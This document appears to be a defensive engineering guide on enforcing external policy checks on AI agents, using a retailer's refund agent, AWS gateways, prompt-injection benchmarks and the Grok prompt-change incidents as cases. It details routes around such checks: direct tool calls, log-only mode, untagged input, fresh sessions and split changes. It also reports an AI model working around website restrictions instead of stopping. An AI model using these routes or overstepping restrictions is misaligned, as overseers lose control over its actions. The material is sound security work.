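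The comparison favours ActGov in two ways. Zhang and colleagues used half of the attack cases to refine ActGov's policy over 10 rounds, and the other systems got no such preparation. They tested every system on the other half, but because they split the benchmark by pairs of task and attack, the same legitimate task could appear in both halves with different attacks. They also had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have affected its score.

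Agents using ActGov completed far fewer tasks when the policy had been developed on a different benchmark. With a policy developed on AgentDojo, the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60.0% under a policy developed for AgentDyn. When the AgentDyn policy was used on AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attacks succeeded in either case, because the policies blocked most of what they didn't cover. A company that adds tools every month would have to keep updating such a policy or accept more and more refusals.

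### The price of refusing legitimate work

Whether a defence is worth its refusals depends partly on how common attacks are. On AgentDojo, with DeepSeek's model, ActGov prevented about six successful attacks in every 100 attempts. It also led the model to complete about 12 fewer of every 100 ordinary tasks.

Suppose the retailer's agent receives 100,000 requests a month, of which 100 contain an attack. If the benchmark rates applied, ActGov would prevent about six successful attacks and leave about 12,000 more legitimate requests unfinished. It would break even if one successful attack cost about 2,000 times as much as one unfinished request. If staff can finish a request for $5, the break-even cost is about $10,000 per attack. A single refund under $500 is far below that, but an attack on an agent that can transfer company funds might cost that much.

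This calculation uses a fixed number of attacks, but removing the defence could increase that number because customers who discover that an agent is easy to manipulate may tell others. The retailer could also use a simpler policy that compares each refund with a fixed limit, which should refuse far fewer valid requests than a general policy that has to cover email, travel and banking.

Some refusals come from careless configuration and are easy to fix. In Jing's experiment, the policy gate refused none of the 54 ordinary tasks, and all six refusals came from the sandbox. Jing traces them to a mismatch between the two. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder as well as the agent's working area, while the sandbox allowed changes only in the working area. Aligning them could remove some refusals without weakening the intended policy, although the sandbox correctly protected its own files.

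Other refusals reflect a conflict between blocking malicious tools and admitting harmless ones. Ravindran and Deochake tested whether their system could tell eight malicious tools from eight harmless ones. The logic program rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones when it used descriptions, system activity and trial runs. When it also had an analysis of the tools' source code, it rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones. A simpler scoring program that also had the source code analysis rejected all eight malicious tools and five harmless ones.

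More evidence didn't resolve the conflict, because some harmless tools have dangerous abilities. One administrative tool could run other programs and capture the screen, as a malicious tool might. The logic program restricted every harmless tool it admitted. These restrictions don't count as errors in the accuracy figures, but users would notice them.

The response to a violation also affects how much work is lost. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tests four responses: ending the whole task, blocking the action and continuing, stopping the tool without returning a result, and telling the agent which rule it broke so it can replan. If the check wrongly refuses a refund, ending the task leaves the customer with nothing. Explaining the refusal avoids that, but it may also help a manipulated agent search for another way to reach the same goal, so the check must apply to every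 new attempt.

Microsoft's 15 legitimate prompts can't show how often a policy wrongly blocks legitimate actions, because the rules already covered them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* provides a better test because its simulation includes legitimate actions that no fixed policy anticipated, which the policy could wrongly refuse. The simulation assumes that these make up 5% of agents' actions and that agents try again after half of all denials.

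### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Microsoft's toolkit scored 0.00% and Jing's system 7.7%, but on different tests, so the figures don't show that the toolkit is safer. The toolkit's engine was tested on 45 requests that its rules plainly excluded, while Jing's system was tested on 117 commands written to get past it. Either system might do much better or worse on the other's test.

Small samples add uncertainty. For Jing's nine successes in 117 attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.1% to 14.0%. A score of zero can also be misleading, because an engine that missed 6% of all possible attacks would still have about a 6% chance of stopping all 45 in a random sample. Microsoft's prompts aren't a random sample of real attacks, so this calculation understates the uncertainty.

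Results can differ widely on the same benchmark too. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks on undefended models in AgentDojo succeeded 3.1% to 6.9% of the time, depending on the model. In *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, attacks on undefended models succeeded 44.1% to 46.5% of the time on AgentDojo's banking tasks and 59.0% to 70.5% of the time on its Slack tasks. The two studies used different models and sets of tasks, so comparing a drop from 6% to zero in one with a drop from 70% to zero in the other reveals little about which policy engine is better.

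*Sapien* (2026) points out that standard tests don't separate the strength of the policy from the model's own resistance to manipulation. If a model ignores a malicious email, it never makes the harmful call, and the defence gets credit even if its policy would have allowed that call. A similar attack could succeed against a later model or with a better-written email.

To separate the two, *Sapien* assumes that the attacker controls the agent and can propose any tool call. An attack counts as a failure if the policy completely forbids a tool the attack needs, and as a success if the policy would allow a known sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. A second AI model searches for other permitted sequences. This is a stricter test of the policy, although a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful sequence exists.

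Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks with a Llama model, *NOMOS* reports a 10.5% attack success rate by the benchmark's own scoring. The rate for the same runs is zero when it counts only malicious calls that changed something. The benchmark's scoring also counts some attacks that aim only to affect the agent's written answer, and some calls that the gate stopped.

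The count of successful attacks can also be too low. On the banking tasks, *NOMOS* reports zero successful attacks by both methods, yet malicious instructions still diverted payments to people the user had paid before. The benchmark didn't score these payments as successful attacks, even though the money went to the wrong person.

In its own test, the retailer could assume that the agent will send any refund request it can, and count the money the payment service pays out. The test should include real past claims as well as attacks, so that the retailer also learns how many customers with valid claims the policy would turn away.

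## How can harm get past an external check that works?

The retailer can lose money even if nobody has tampered with the refund agent's policy engine and the engine applies every rule correctly. A call may never reach the engine, the gateway may fail to act on the engine's decision, several permitted actions may add up to something harmful, or the engine may lack a fact that a rule depends on.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

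AWS applies a gateway's policy only to traffic that goes through the gateway. Any software with a credential that the refund tool accepts can call the tool directly.

An agent may find a way past an external check without an attacker's help. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping.

#### How the refund tool can recognise the gateway

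The remedy is to make the refund tool accept calls only from the gateway's identity. If the tool is a function on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, the gateway can call it only under the gateway's own service role, according to AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway*. The retailer can therefore name that role in the function's resource policy, which lists who may call it.

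The function's list isn't enough alone, because within one AWS account a role can call a function if either the list or the role's own permissions allow it. A developer with general permission to call Lambda functions could still reach the refund tool, so the retailer has to remove that permission from every role, including the agent's, except the gateway's.

For other kinds of tool, AWS offers several ways to authorise the gateway's calls, and some of them don't prove that a call came through the gateway.

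| Method | What it proves to the tool | What else the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's service role | The caller holds that role | A restriction that lets only the gateway use the role |
| API key | The caller has the key | Storage that keeps the key away from developers and the agent |
| User's login token, passed on unchanged | Which user logged in | A separate check that the call came from the gateway |
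| No authorisation | Nothing | A different method, as AWS itself recommends |

Tools that rely on the gateway's service role share the same permissions, and those permissions limit what any caller can do through that gateway. If a marketing agent uses the same gateway as the refund agent, only the policy prevents the marketing agent from using the payment service. AWS recommends separate gateways, with separate roles, for tools of different sensitivity.

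To test this, the security team can call the refund tool directly under the agent's role, requesting a $1 refund on a test order. The tool should reject the call. The team then repeats the call under every other role in the account, and sends the same refund through the gateway last. The gateway call should succeed, which rules out a broken tool as the reason for the earlier rejections.

#### Models and tools outside the governed service

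The organisation-wide filter described earlier has a similar limit. AWS applies it automatically only to model calls made to Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock Guardrails can also check text for a model hosted elsewhere, but the application has to request each check, so the checks depend on code that developers write.

Network rules can block this route. If the agent's environment can connect only to approved model services, a developer who wants a model from another service has to request access to it. The security team can test the rule by trying to reach an unapproved service from inside that environment.

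Besides blocking unapproved tools, companies need a list of approved ones. OpenAI advises them to keep an inventory that records each approved tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. Updates also need approval, because a connector that only reads records may gain the ability to change them when its supplier releases a new version. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

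The gateway denies new actions by default, but a rule that permits every action on the gateway also permits new ones as soon as they are added. The retailer can check for such a rule by adding a harmless, unapproved tool to a test copy of the gateway and seeing whether the agent can call it.

### Settings that look like enforcement

A gateway can receive every call, check it against a correct policy and still block nothing. The usual cause is log-only mode, which a team may leave on after testing or may never have chosen. AWS's developer guide gives enforcement as the default, while its API reference requires the caller to specify a mode. But AWS's experimental library for setting up policy engines from code defaults to log-only, so a developer who uses it without specifying a mode gets a gateway that doesn't block any calls.

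Log-only mode can also hide a fault that later makes a team reluctant to turn on enforcement. AWS warns that if the gateway's role lacks permission to read the policy engine's configuration, the engine fails silently in log-only mode, and the problem surfaces only when enforcement starts. The gateway then denies every call because the policy permissions are missing. A team whose refund agent stops working on launch day may well switch back to log-only mode as a temporary fix. AWS's command-line tool makes this more likely, because the role it creates for a gateway doesn't include the policy permissions.

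A sample rule can have the same effect as log-only mode. One of the library's examples, labelled for development, permits every action on a gateway and comes with a setting that ignores validation warnings. If that rule reaches production, an auditor will find the engine attached and enforcing, but only forbid rules will restrict the agent.

An AgentCore engine with no rules denies everything, whereas Microsoft warns that its toolkit allows everything if nobody has loaded a policy. In Microsoft's example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets the policy files, and the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends strict mode, which denies any action that no rule permits, and supplies a command that reports which policies are loaded.

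#### The input-tag setting

Bedrock Guardrails lets an application tag the part of its input that the filter should check. AWS charges by the amount of text checked, so tags can save the retailer from paying to check the same fixed instructions on every call.

A filter that checks only tagged content skips whatever the application leaves untagged. If a developer tags the customer's message but not the documents the agent retrieves, the filter won't check those documents, even if they contain hidden instructions.

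The central team sets whether the filter follows the application's tags ("honor") or checks the whole input ("ignore"). In its preview guide, AWS tells administrators to choose "ignore" so that accounts can't bypass the filter by tagging only part of the content. But the sample policy directly below that advice uses "honor", so anyone who copies it gets the weaker setting.

The central team can use a harmless test phrase to find out which value is in force. The team configures the filter to block the phrase, then sends the phrase from an application account in an untagged part of the input. If the model answers normally, the filter is checking only the tagged parts.

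#### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if a fault lets actions through, and fails closed if a fault stops them. The same product can do either, depending on the fault. The table uses documentation from Microsoft and Google, and AWS documentation on encryption, permissions and session rules.

| Fault | Result | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit has no policies loaded | It allows every action | Open |
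| Microsoft's toolkit has an error while evaluating a policy | It denies the action | Closed |
| AgentCore's gateway lacks permission to consult the engine | It denies every call, if enforcing | Closed |
| AgentCore's engine can't use its encryption key | It denies every call | Closed |
| A request has no session identifier, but a rule needs one | The gateway returns an error | Closed |
| Google's Model Armor is unreachable | Requests continue without screening | Open |

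Failing closed, which means blocking an action when the check breaks, is the better choice for refunds because a delayed refund is easier to correct than a mistaken one. It would be the wrong choice for an agent that freezes stolen payment cards, because blocking the agent leaves the thief with a working card. The company therefore has to decide for each action whether blocking or allowing it would do less harm when the check breaks.

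An hourly test covers most of these settings. A program sends the gateway requests for a $620 refund and a $20 refund on test orders whose payments go to an account the retailer owns. The gateway should refuse the first and allow the second. If it allows both, the cause may be log-only mode, missing rules or a leftover sample rule. If it refuses both, the check has probably failed closed. The team should also remove the policies and revoke the gateway's permissions in a test copy of the system, to learn how it fails before a failure affects customers.

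### Permitted actions that combine into harm

The retailer faces a risk much like Microsoft's example of a permitted database read followed by a permitted Slack post. Its refund agent needs to read customer records and email customers. If it reads one customer's address and emails it to another customer, the engine may correctly allow both steps.

OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as one at a time, and singles out the pairing of access to sensitive data with the ability to send messages outside. A company with 60 tools has 1,770 possible pairs, but if eight of the tools read personal data and five others send something outside the company, the team has only 40 pairs of this kind to examine.

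#### What rules about earlier calls add

AgentCore's temporal policies, written in Dogwood, let the engine use the session's history. The service records up to three kinds of event for each tool: a request, a response if the tool succeeds, and an error if the policy denies the call or the tool fails. A rule can look for one of these events within a set period and compare its contents with the current call.

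AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may transfer money only to an account it looked up within the past hour. This rule stops the agent from sending money to an account number it made up. The retailer could apply the same rule to order numbers.

| Earlier in the session | Refund requested on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | Order A | Deny |
| Lookup returned order A | Order A | Allow |
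| Lookup returned order A | Order B | Deny |

This kind of rule can compare several fields at once. If the lookup returns the order's age in days, the rule can require the refund request to give the same age. That would fix the false order date problem described earlier.

To prevent the address leak, the retailer could forbid the agent from emailing anyone outside the company after it has read a confidential record. The rule should be triggered by the read request rather than the response, because AWS records the response shortly after the call finishes. Until then, the agent would have the record and could still send the email. The drawback is that a failed read also blocks the email.

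The reverse mistake is possible with a rule that forbids a second transfer within a minute of the first. If the rule matches requests, the engine counts the current request as an earlier one and forbids every transfer. The rule has to match completed transfers instead.

AWS also shows how to make an approval expire after one completed transfer, so the next transfer needs a new approval. But a rule that requires two approvals can't check that two different people gave them, because it only counts approval events. A company that wants two different people to approve a large refund has to enforce that in the approval system.

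#### What these rules cost

Temporal rules need a record of every session, and InfoQ reports that evaluation can take longer as the record grows. The record may contain sensitive data, so the company needs a policy on how long to keep it. AWS limits each engine to 25 temporal policies, with up to three conditions on history in each. Losing formal analysis may matter more to an approver, who can no longer rely on the comparison tool to show whether an edit has loosened the rules.

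Temporal policies also don't govern calls between a gateway and an agent it calls as a tool if the two are in different AWS accounts or regions, and session history doesn't carry over between accounts. This complicates the earlier suggestion to keep the gateway in an account that developers can't administer. AWS requires the gateway and all its tools to be in the same account, so the retailer would have to move the refund tool there too, and it should test whether a session started in the developers' account works as expected.

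The greatest weakness is that the caller can clear the history by starting a new session. AWS therefore warns that a limit on the number of calls is "not a security control against a determined caller". A component that neither the model nor the developers control should assign the session ID, and the payment service should still enforce the limit on each order's total.

A rule about the order of actions can also block useful work. The agent may need to read a confidential note before emailing a customer about a refund, and a simple rule forbids that email whatever it contains. AWS lets a company add a filter so that the engine blocks the message only if it contains something like an account number. This lets the agent do some of the blocked work, but a filter can miss confidential information that has been paraphrased.

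The retailer can test its rules with an invented customer with a distinctive address. The team asks the agent to read the customer's record and then email a summary to an outside mailbox that the team controls. It repeats the test with the two calls sent together, and again with the email in a new session. If the address reaches the mailbox, the team can see in the log which condition failed to match.

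### Facts the engine doesn't have

Rules about call history help when the harm is visible in the sequence of calls. Sometimes the whole sequence looks ordinary, and only a fact recorded elsewhere makes it wrong. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent shares all three files in the folder: a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources staff may read, but neither its name nor the folder listing shows this.

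In this case, the user means well and has permission to share files, the agent does what the user asked, and no attacker is involved.

#### The PhantomPolicy test

Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, built a test called PhantomPolicy with 120 cases of office email and file sharing. In 60 cases, the obvious way to complete the task breaks a company rule. These violations include writing to a lawyer whose engagement has ended, deleting an email thread that matters to a live legal dispute, and sending an outside partner a summary based partly on an internal report. The other 60 cases are safe, including close matches where the same kind of action is allowed.

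The test company has 30 contacts and 40 documents. Three of the contacts are called John Chen: a current outside lawyer, a former one, and an employee. The tools return ordinary business data without labels such as "confidential", so the agent can't find the relevant fact by reading more carefully.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted every case, and people reviewed all 600 runs. Each model broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Each also broke them in two to eight of the 60 safe cases, by doing something the designers hadn't expected.

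Wu and Gong then put the company's general rules in the prompt but still left out the facts about particular people and files. Violations in the risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. The improvement varied widely by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 breaking the rules in 15 of the 60 cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 51.

The baseline rates are probably higher than most companies would see. Wu and Gong prompted the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which discourages the caution these cases call for. They chose this prompt as typical of how companies deploy agents, and acknowledge that another prompt could give quite different results.

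#### A check with access to the facts

Wu and Gong also built an external check, Sentinel, that has the missing facts. It holds a map of the company's people, documents, projects and groups, with details such as who may read each document and whether each contact is still active. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel works through it as follows:

1. It translates the action into changes to the map. Sharing a file with someone, for example, becomes a flow of data from the file to that person.
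2. It applies the changes to a temporary copy of the map.
3. It checks the copy against seven rules, such as one that bars internal data from flowing to outsiders.
4. It allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

Sentinel also records which files the agent has read. If the agent then sends an email, Sentinel treats the email as possibly containing data from any of those files. This lets Sentinel detect the summary based partly on an internal report, even though each read was harmless.

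For comparison, Wu and Gong ran a simple filter that looks for visible signs of trouble, such as sums of money or the word "salary". They didn't intend it to represent the best commercial products.

| Check | Violations blocked, out of 304 | Safe runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on visible text | 122 (40.1%) | 5 |
| Sentinel | 267 (87.8%) | 5 |

Sentinel was 93.0% accurate overall, compared with 68.8% for the filter. Of its 37 misses, 10 were risky cases in which it asked for clarification. Wu and Gong count those as misses because Sentinel didn't stop the violation by itself, although a well-informed user might have. Another 13 were supposedly safe cases in which a model did something unexpected.

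These results show what is possible under favourable conditions. Sentinel's map contained every fact that the cases required, and the same researchers designed the cases and the rules. They also tested Sentinel on completed agent runs. It would have made the same decision on each call in live use, but this test can't show what the agent would have tried after a block.

#### What happens as facts go missing

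No real company has a complete map, so Wu and Gong removed people and documents from theirs at random and measured how many violations Sentinel still caught. With the full map, Sentinel caught every violation in this part of the study.

| Share of people and documents left in the map | Average share of violations caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

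Detection depends on some facts far more than others. Removing one outside contact who appeared in many cases cut detection by 23.3%. Removing the labels that mark people and documents as internal or external reduced detection to 40.0%, because most of the rules depend on them. A company with limited time should start with those labels and its most frequent outside contacts.

The missing records never caused Sentinel to block a safe action. Users complain about wrongful refusals but have no reason to report an action that went through, so a company could lose half its detection without receiving any complaints.

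The remedy begins with listing the facts each rule needs, which system holds each fact, and how old that fact may be. If the retailer forbids refunds to accounts under fraud investigation, the gateway needs the investigators' current list, not last month's copy. When a fact is missing, the check should refuse the action or ask a person who knows the answer. Asking the customer or the agent wouldn't help, since neither has the investigators' list.

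To test this, the retailer can take 100 recent refunds that the engine allowed and compare the facts the engine used with the original records. It can also add a test account to the investigators' list and measure how long the gateway keeps paying refunds to that account.

### Measuring coverage

The retailer also needs a regular measure of how much activity the gateway actually checks. The gateway's log can't provide it alone, because a call that took another route isn't in the log. The count has to start at the tool, where the money leaves:

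coverage = refunds paid that also appear in the gateway log ÷ all refunds paid that the policy should govern

Both records need the same identifier for each request, so an auditor can match them exactly instead of guessing from times and amounts. OpenAI recommends keeping records that link each attempt to the policy decision and the resulting effect.

Suppose the payment service paid 2,000 refunds last week and 1,940 have a matching entry in the gateway log, so coverage is 97%. Of the other 60, 45 came from the nightly job, 12 came from the call centre's script, and nobody can explain the remaining three. The retailer can route the job and the script through the gateway or add equivalent checks to the payment service. The three unexplained refunds need an investigation.

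Counting refunds can understate the problem if the unmatched ones are large. If the week's refunds totaled $160,000 and the 60 unmatched ones totaled $24,000, the gateway checked only 85% of the money refunded.

The auditor should also check the decision in each matching entry. If 30 of the 1,940 entries are marked "deny", the gateway received those calls and the engine correctly denied them, but the payment service paid anyway. Log-only mode is the most likely explanation. A harmful combination of permitted calls, or a refund based on an outdated fact, would still count as fully covered, so the retailer needs the tests for those gaps even at 100% coverage.

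## What protection remains when one team controls both code and policy?

In a company without a separate security team, the developers who release the refund agent may also write its policy, attach the engine to the gateway and have permission to detach it. The gateway still checks every call it receives, but how much this protects the retailer depends on what causes the problem.

| Source of trouble | Example | Protection left when developers own the policy |
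|---|---|---|
| Manipulated model | A customer's false story persuades the agent to propose a $620 refund | Strong, if the agent can't use the developers' permissions |
| Outside attacker | Someone takes control of the agent's program | Strong, until the attacker gets a developer's credentials |
| Honest mistake | A developer misplaces a decimal point | Good for mistakes in the code, poor for mistakes in the policy |
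| Stolen developer account | A thief logs in as a developer and raises the limit | Little beyond a record of the change |
| Team that wants the rule gone | Developers who are tired of complaints delete the limit | Little beyond a record of the change |

The gateway refuses a $620 refund no matter who wrote the $500 rule, so shared ownership doesn't help a manipulated model or an attacker who has only the agent's permissions. Shared ownership starts to matter if the agent runs under a developer's login, which is a tempting shortcut in an early version. The agent can then edit the policy, and anyone who manipulates the agent may be able to raise the limit.

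Keeping the rule separate from the code still protects against some honest mistakes. If a bug turns a $45.00 refund into $4,500, the gateway refuses it. But if the developers wrongly believe that the 90 days run from delivery, they will probably write that into both the agent and the policy, and their tests won't catch the error.

When one team controls both code and policy, a thief with a developer's login can raise the refund limit, collect a refund and put the limit back. The external policy engine adds one step for the thief and one entry to the log. If another team had to approve the change, the thief would also need a second account or a careless approver.

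Developers who also control the policy can remove a rule without bypassing the gateway, by publishing a looser policy for it to enforce. The policy's history records the change, but the record deters them only if someone outside the team reads it.

### The Grok incidents

In 2025, xAI twice reported an unapproved change to how Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, was instructed through its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Neither change involved an external policy, but a policy file that the same employees could edit would have been just as vulnerable to unapproved changes.

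#### February 2025: reviewers missed a change

Days after xAI released Grok 3, users found that its prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". One user discovered this by asking Grok to print the instructions it followed when naming the biggest spreader of disinformation on X.

Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. Babuschkin also said that code reviewers missed it, according to eWeek. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the review came before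 a larger update, in which a single line would be easy to overlook.

xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt. The Decoder objects that the prompt itself told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only meant to keep Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident.

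#### May 2025: someone avoided the review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a case where a user asked about a picture of a dog and got such a reply.

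VentureBeat reproduces the statement xAI published the next day. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. It also admitted that someone had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes. xAI restored the earlier prompt and announced three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so the public could review each change.
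- It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

xAI didn't name the person responsible or explain how the change got past the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the person had ordinary access to the live prompt or used an administrator's power to override the process. More careful reviewers might have prevented the February incident, but they couldn't have stopped a change that never reached them.

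Publishing the prompt also has limits. In April, The Decoder found that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about those methods.

#### Later cases

Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler in July 2025. xAI blamed an update to Grok-related code late on July 7 that brought back retired instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours, although xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning. xAI tested the instructions line by line to find the cause, removed the retired code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

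This failure was different because a code update changed the instructions in effect, so a review that covered only edits to the current prompt would miss it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding weekend xAI had updated its published instructions to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Public notice also had limits here, since anyone could read that change but the public had no power to stop it.

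In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and users began asking Grok to "undress" people in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that in 11 days Grok produced 3 million sexualised images, 23,000 of which appeared to depict children.

Former employees said in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings. Its AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and safety staff at X struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. A source said in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* (Gold) that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok. Many of these accounts are anonymous. Musk said he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that users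 sometimes got unexpected results by hacking its prompts.

In January 2026, xAI announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing (Bloomberg Government, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). If the former employees are right, nobody needed to evade a review, because the people with authority to set the limits wanted looser ones.

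An August 2026 incident had a different reported cause. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes false accusations against Musk to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that the model reads. An external check on Grok's posts could help against such an attack even if xAI's developers controlled the check.

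### Two teams that are separate only on paper

A company can appoint a policy owner and require approval for every change, yet still leave developers in control, for example through shared administrator accounts. Suppose five people know the password to an account that can both release the agent and edit the gateway. Any of them could propose a change under their own name and approve it through the shared account, and the log wouldn't show who approved it.

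Broad permissions have a similar effect even if everyone has their own account. AWS offers a ready-made policy that grants full access to AgentCore. If the retailer gives it to both developers and security staff to save time, the two teams have the same powers over AgentCore.

Some approvers don't read what they approve. A security analyst who receives ten harmless proposals a day may approve the eleventh after only a glance. The retailer can look for long proposals that were approved within seconds. A year without refusals is harder to interpret, because the developers may simply write good rules.

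The approver's place in the company also matters, because a reviewer who reports to the refund agent's product manager has to refuse changes that their own boss wants. Former xAI engineer Devin Kim describes a more serious version of this conflict in a lawsuit against the company. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that his supervisor, xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, rejected proposed safety mechanisms although Musk expected proper safety testing. Kim also alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI didn't immediately respond to requests for comment.

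Finally, a security team may depend on developers to explain the rule. An analyst who can't read Cedar might ask what a new condition does, then approve it based on the developer's description. The division of responsibilities that Aurelius and Vitruvius propose carries this risk, because the developers who put the agent's rules into code also test whether those rules resist attack and build the agent's emergency stop switch. The business owner signs off on new capabilities but relies mainly on evidence from the team that wants approval.

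The reviewer can remedy this by writing a few of the test cases from the business requirement, without looking at the proposed rule. If the results differ from what the reviewer expected, the developer has to explain why.

### An audit of who holds both powers

An organisation chart won't reveal these overlaps. The retailer needs a list of everyone who can both release code and change or disable the policy, which it can build in five steps:

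1. List the permissions that can put new agent code into use. On AWS these include UpdateAgentRuntime. The list should also cover the right to merge code and to edit the release system's instructions.
2. List the permissions that can change or disable the policy. These include creating, updating or deleting a policy, updating or deleting the gateway or its connections to tools, deleting the engine, and changing the list of required reviewers.
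3. Add the indirect routes. Someone who can edit roles, reset other people's logins or grant emergency access can acquire either power.
4. Replace accounts with people. Expand every group, name everyone who knows a shared password, and trace each automated account to the people who can change its instructions.
5. Mark everyone who appears on both lists, and record who manages them.

The results might look like this:

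| Person | How they can release code | How they can change the policy | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior developer | Merges agent code | Administers the policy repository and can remove the security reviewer | Move repository administration to the platform team |
| Platform engineer on call | Can release the agent in an emergency | Can update the gateway | Make the release permission temporary and alert the policy owner when someone uses it |
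| Former developer, now a security analyst | Still has the old developer role | Approves policies | Remove the old role |
| IT administrator | Can reset a developer's login | Can reset a policy owner's login | Keep the access, but alert both account holders and the audit team to every reset |

The list may never be empty, because someone has to administer the accounts. The aim is to keep it short and make sure someone else learns when a person on it uses either power.

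Knowing who people report to helps identify pressure that access permissions don't show. If the policy's only approver and the agent's developers report to the same product manager, that manager may effectively control both the policy and the code without an account on either system.

Permission lists are easy to misread, so the retailer should also test a few of the results. In a test copy of the system, it can ask a developer who supposedly can't change the policy to try to raise the limit or switch the engine to log-only mode. AWS recommends reviewing permissions periodically. The retailer should also repeat the audit whenever someone changes jobs, because people often gain new access without losing the old.

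### What a careful reviewer is worth

An invented example shows how much the quality of review can matter. Suppose the retailer makes 200 rule changes a year, and 2% of them, or four, are more permissive than anyone intended. A reviewer who catches 60% of those four lets through 1.6 a year on average, while one who catches 20% lets through 3.2.

If mistakes occur independently, the chance that at least one bad change gets through in a year is:

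chance = 1 − (1 − 0.02 × share missed)^200

The table also assumes that each review takes 20 minutes, or about 67 hours a year in total.

| | No review | Reviewer catches 20% | Reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes that get through each year | 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 98% | 96% | 80% |
| Hours of review per mistake caught | None | 83 | 28 |

The careful reviewer lets through half as many bad changes as the careless one, but the retailer should still expect at least one in most years. It also needs a way, therefore, to find bad rules after they take effect.

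Suppose an outsider checks all the live rules every three months and catches every mistake. A bad rule then lasts about 45 days on average. With the careful reviewer, the retailer has about 72 days of exposure a year (1.6 × 45), counting each bad rule separately. With the careless reviewer and a monthly check, a bad rule lasts about 15 days on average, and exposure falls to about 48 days (3.2 × 15). In this example, frequent checks make up for poor approval, although even one day could be expensive if the bad rule has no upper limit.

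The retailer can estimate how often a reviewer catches overly permissive proposals by occasionally submitting one that is blocked from release. Ten of these tests are too few to reliably distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%.

This calculation covers only honest mistakes. Someone who wants to weaken the policy could split the change into harmless-looking parts, send it to the least careful reviewer, or avoid review, as happened in xAI's May incident.

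### Substitutes for small teams

A company with three developers and a finance manager can't staff separate platform and security teams, but it can still make it harder for one person to loosen a rule unnoticed.

The simplest measure is to make looser rules wait 24 hours before taking effect, while stricter ones apply immediately. If a thief uses a developer's account to raise the refund limit, the real developer has a day to notice. The delay also gives colleagues time to reconsider a change they made under pressure. The drawback is that urgent refunds above the limit have to wait too, unless staff can pay them by hand.

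A delay is much more useful if someone outside the team hears about the change. The release system could email the finance manager: "The refund limit will rise from $500 to $5,000 at 3 p.m. tomorrow." The finance manager can ask why without being able to read Cedar, but must have the power to cancel the change. The system should also send a short weekly email, even if nothing has changed, so that the finance manager notices if someone turns the emails off.

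An organization where one team controls both code and policy should copy its logs to an account that the developers can't edit. This won't stop a bad change, but it prevents whoever made it from erasing the evidence. The logs should record changes to the policy, the gateway and the release system.

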